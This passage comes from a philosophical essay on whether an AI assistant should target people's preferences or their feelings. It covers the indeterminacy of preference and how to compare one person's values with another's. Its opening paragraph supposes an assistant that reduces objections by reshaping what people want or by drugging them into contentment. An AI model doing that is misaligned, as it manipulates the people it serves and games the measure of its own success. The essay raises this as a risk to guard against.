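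An assistant could reduce people's objections under either target. With a preference target, it could encourage them to want whatever it already supplies, and with a hedonic target, it could give them a drug that made them content. In both cases, fewer complaints would look like success. The right to object therefore needs protection that does not depend on the system's own estimate of how well it is doing.

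Newborns can cry and hens can struggle, but neither can object by explaining that the system has misunderstood them. In practice, this counts against a hedonic target only because such a target usually covers them. A preference target that included them would have the same problem, and one that covered only adult humans would avoid it by leaving them out.

### Ignorance of a fact and the absence of one

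The arguments so far have mostly assumed that Ben has a definite preference, even if nobody can ever observe it. But there may be no fact about what he prefers, just as there is no fact about which of two fictional twins was born first if the novelist never says. If so, preference targets have a problem that may not arise for feelings.

The philosopher W. V. Quine made the best-known argument of this kind, about language. He imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word may mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts", and the linguist can make either fit everything the speakers would ever say by adjusting the rest of the translation. George stresses in *Quine's Indeterminacy* that Quine meant that if one translation is correct, many others are equally correct and no fact singles one out, not that the right translation is hard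 to find. Critics have replied that theories in physics also go beyond the evidence, and that Quine never properly explained why there should be facts in physics but none in translation.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes how Donald Davidson extended Quine's idea from meanings to minds. On Davidson's account, an interpreter has to work out what people mean and what they believe at the same time, and can do so only by assuming that they are mostly right and mostly consistent. More than one interpretation may remain possible, but Davidson found this no more worrying than measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. The comparison works when interpretations differ only in how they record the same pattern, but it fails for Ben because the two interpretations lead to different actions. A person dresses the same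 way whichever scale the thermometer uses, but an assistant would hide Ben's cigarettes under one interpretation and fetch them under the other.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, starts with all the physical facts about a man called Karl and asks for his beliefs, desires and meanings. His question is "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could find them out. His answer is a set of constraints. For example, an interpretation should represent Karl as believing and wanting roughly what we would in his place, and as acting in ways that serve those wants. Lewis was confident that the constraints would leave one solution, apart from technical details of grammar. If someone proved that two solutions satisfied them perfectly, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

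Lewis (1983) later wrote, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, that he had treated Karl too much as an isolated individual and not enough as a member of a kind. An observer can then use what a state usually does in other people to help identify it in Karl. This would help an observer recognise Ben's craving as a craving, even if it worked oddly in his case. But it would not show whether the craving or the resolution is what Ben really wants, because both are typical of human beings. Lewis is confident that some further constraint would decide the matter, but this is a hope about how the theory will turn out. If designers added a constraint because they disapproved of smoking, that would be a normative assumption.

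Daniel Dennett's position fits Ben best. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) holds that beliefs and desires are real patterns in behaviour, which let us predict people far more efficiently than physics would. But a pattern never fits perfectly, and two interpreters may find different patterns and dismiss different parts of the behaviour as noise. Both may predict well enough to win money betting on what the person will do. Dennett thinks there may then be no deeper fact that makes one of them right. In Ben's case, one interpreter dismisses his cigarettes as noise and the other dismisses the locked drawer. "Noise" plays the same role here as "mistake" does in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

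Ben's craving and his resolution to quit are both facts about his mind, though there may be no further fact about which one is his real preference. This doubt doesn't apply to everything people want. On any sensible interpretation, the man with the gin and tonic does not want to drink petrol. A fact about someone's real preference seems most likely to be missing when they are divided, or when, like Greta, they would have settled on different values after reading the same documents in a different order.

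Valence realists think that if Fiona's father is in pain at night, he is in pain whether or not anyone interprets him that way. On this view, a hedonic target aims at a real but hidden fact, while a preference target sometimes has no fact to aim at. That is a serious problem for anyone who promised that an AI system would discover what people want, because in those cases there is nothing for research to find.

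It is less clear that the absence of a fact is more dangerous. If nothing settles what Ben really wants, an assistant cannot be wrong about it in the way it can be wrong about the weather. Designers can ask Ben to choose a rule when he is calm, give him a way to change it, and defend the arrangement as fair. They may still choose badly, but everyone can see and dispute their choice. A mistaken linking law, by contrast, could leave Fiona's father in agony for years while every sensor indicated that he was comfortable.

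The contrast also depends on accepting realism about feelings and rejecting it about preferences. Someone who thinks that pain consists in a pattern of functions may find no fact to aim at in borderline cases such as newborns. Someone who shares Lewis's confidence will think that there is a definite but hidden fact about what Ben prefers. It is still reasonable to combine realism about pain with doubt about "real" preferences, because a pain occurs at a particular time, while a statement about what someone really wants summarises many states that may conflict.

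### Comparing one person with another

Both targets have a further hidden variable when a system serves more than one person. Suppose Ana and Ben share an assistant that must book dinner at restaurant A or restaurant B. Ana values A at 1 and B at 0, while Ben values A at 0 and B at 0.6. The total is 1 for A and 0.6 for B, so an assistant that maximises the total books A.

Now double Ben's numbers. He still prefers B, and he would accept exactly the same gambles, because all his expected values have doubled too. But the total for B is now 1.2, so the assistant books B. If k is the number by which we multiply Ben's values, B wins whenever

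0.6k > 1

and none of Ben's choices reveal k. Armstrong and Mindermann call this sort of ambiguity unproblematic, because rescaling a reward function does not change the order of a person's preferences. They are right about one person. With two people, it can decide where both of them eat.

Harsanyi, the economist who separated true from manifest preferences, also argued for adding people's values together. As *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarises his 1955 theorem, if individuals and society both rank gambles rationally, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are, then social value must be the sum of individual values. An assistant applying the theorem would still need to know which units to use when adding those values.

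Training on comparisons can set the units for measuring preferences without anyone choosing them. If Ana picks A over B 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model puts A ahead by 1 for her. If Ben picks B 95% of the time, it puts B ahead by 3 for him. Adding these scores favours B, although Ben may only be answering more carefully. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues more broadly that a reward model trained on pooled answers from an unrepresentative group of workers follows an implicit rule for weighing people, "not society's preferences". *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) likewise treats alignment as a problem in social choice, the branch of economics that studies voting and other ways of combining preferences.

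Designers could choose the units openly. The zero-one rule gives everyone's best option a value of 1 and their worst a value of 0, and uses gambles to set the values in between. If Ben is indifferent between a third restaurant and a 70% chance of his favourite with a 30% chance of his least favourite, the third restaurant is worth 0.7 to him. The rule is attractive because it needs only information about choices. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, objects that it also makes everything else irrelevant. If two people each have the life they would choose above all others, the rule implies that they are equally well off, even if one is happy and the other is depressed. Its defenders can't reply that nobody would be depressed in their favourite life, because that is a claim about how choices relate to mental states,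 and the rule was supposed to make such claims unnecessary.

Harsanyi's own solution relied on a different kind of preference. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, give the example of someone who not only prefers meat to fish, or fish to meat, but also prefers eating meat as Makena, with Makena's tastes, to eating fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes. Such "extended" preferences rank different people's situations on one scale. Harsanyi thought that everyone would have the same extended preferences if fully informed. He argued that people's tastes have causes, so disagreement should disappear if we include those causes in the description of each life.

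Greaves and Lederman accept that extended preferences make sense, but not that different people's extended preferences would agree. In an example from John Broome, Olga values scholarship and Neil values a high salary. The upbringing that gave Olga her values also makes her prefer a scholar's life, with a scholar's upbringing and tastes, to a banker's life with a banker's upbringing and tastes. Including these causes in the description of each life doesn't remove their effect on her. She may even think that if she were Neil and loved banking, it would be better to be a scholar against her will.

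Such disagreements can make a common ranking circular. Suppose Olga would rather be a scholar and Neil would rather be a banker, but both agree that each job is slightly better for the one who doesn't want it. A ranking that respects both what each wants for their own life and what they agree on has to put Olga the scholar above Olga the banker, Olga the banker above Neil the banker, Neil the banker above Neil the scholar, and Neil the scholar above Olga the scholar, which no scale of wellbeing can do.

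To escape, a defender of Harsanyi has to give something up. One option is to overrule some people's preferences about their own lives, which contradicts the theory that satisfying people's preferences makes them better off. Another is to require every rational person's preferences to respect the true ranking of lives, while allowing them to disagree about lives it doesn't rank against each other. But then a single rational person who considered education a curse would make educated and uneducated lives incomparable, and in a large population almost every comparison would fail for the same reason. The last option is to say that fully rational people never disagree with the true ranking. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because a rational person believes it, and then defining a rational person as someone who believes the truths of arithmetic.

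They suggest two other approaches that may do better. One compares people by the position of an option in each person's ranking. This resembles the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. According to the *Survey*, standard training on pooled comparisons can imitate this rule. But options nobody will get can change the result. If there are only two restaurants, and Ana prefers A while Ben prefers B, each restaurant gets one point and they tie. If restaurant C is added, and Ana ranks it last while Ben ranks it between B and A, then A gets 2 points and B gets 3, although neither person has changed their mind about A or B.

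The other approach treats the strength of a desire as a basic fact that can be the same in two people. Tomasik illustrates what such a fact could be by describing a decision as an election among neurons, in which the strength of a preference depends on the size of the majority and the number of voters. Pulling a hand out of scalding water is an election with many voters and a large majority. Sevilla also thinks that comparisons should rest on matching brain states, but he uses the states that go with evaluating one's life. It is not obvious, though, that a preference matters twice as much because twice as many neurons support it, and anyone who says that it does has assumed something very like a linking law.

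Hedonists say they already have a common unit. Nelson (2020) defends a strict version of hedonism, on which all pleasures feel fundamentally alike and we can in principle calculate someone's welfare by subtracting their total pain from their total pleasure. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* argues that a good joke and a hot bath belong on one scale because pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension, though it admits that our intuitions about this conflict. If so, it makes sense to ask whether Ana's headache is worse than Ben's, just as we can ask whose coffee is hotter. Greaves and Lederman agree that a hedonist can base comparisons on similarities between brain states, a basis that a simple list of each person's preferences does not provide.

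This is an advantage, but it concerns what a comparison means more than how to make one. If we double all of Ben's feelings and halve their effect on what he says and does, his behaviour stays the same, so the assistant still can't infer k from it. To estimate k, the assistant has to compare his brain with Ana's and assume that equal activity means equal feeling. An assistant that measured the strength of desires would have to do the same, and if desires are themselves felt, it would need much the same unit.

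Rough comparisons require much less information. Greaves and Lederman mention a man who gives five dollars towards a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region. We can be sure that he loses far less than the child can expect to gain, even without knowing the exact value of k for either of them.
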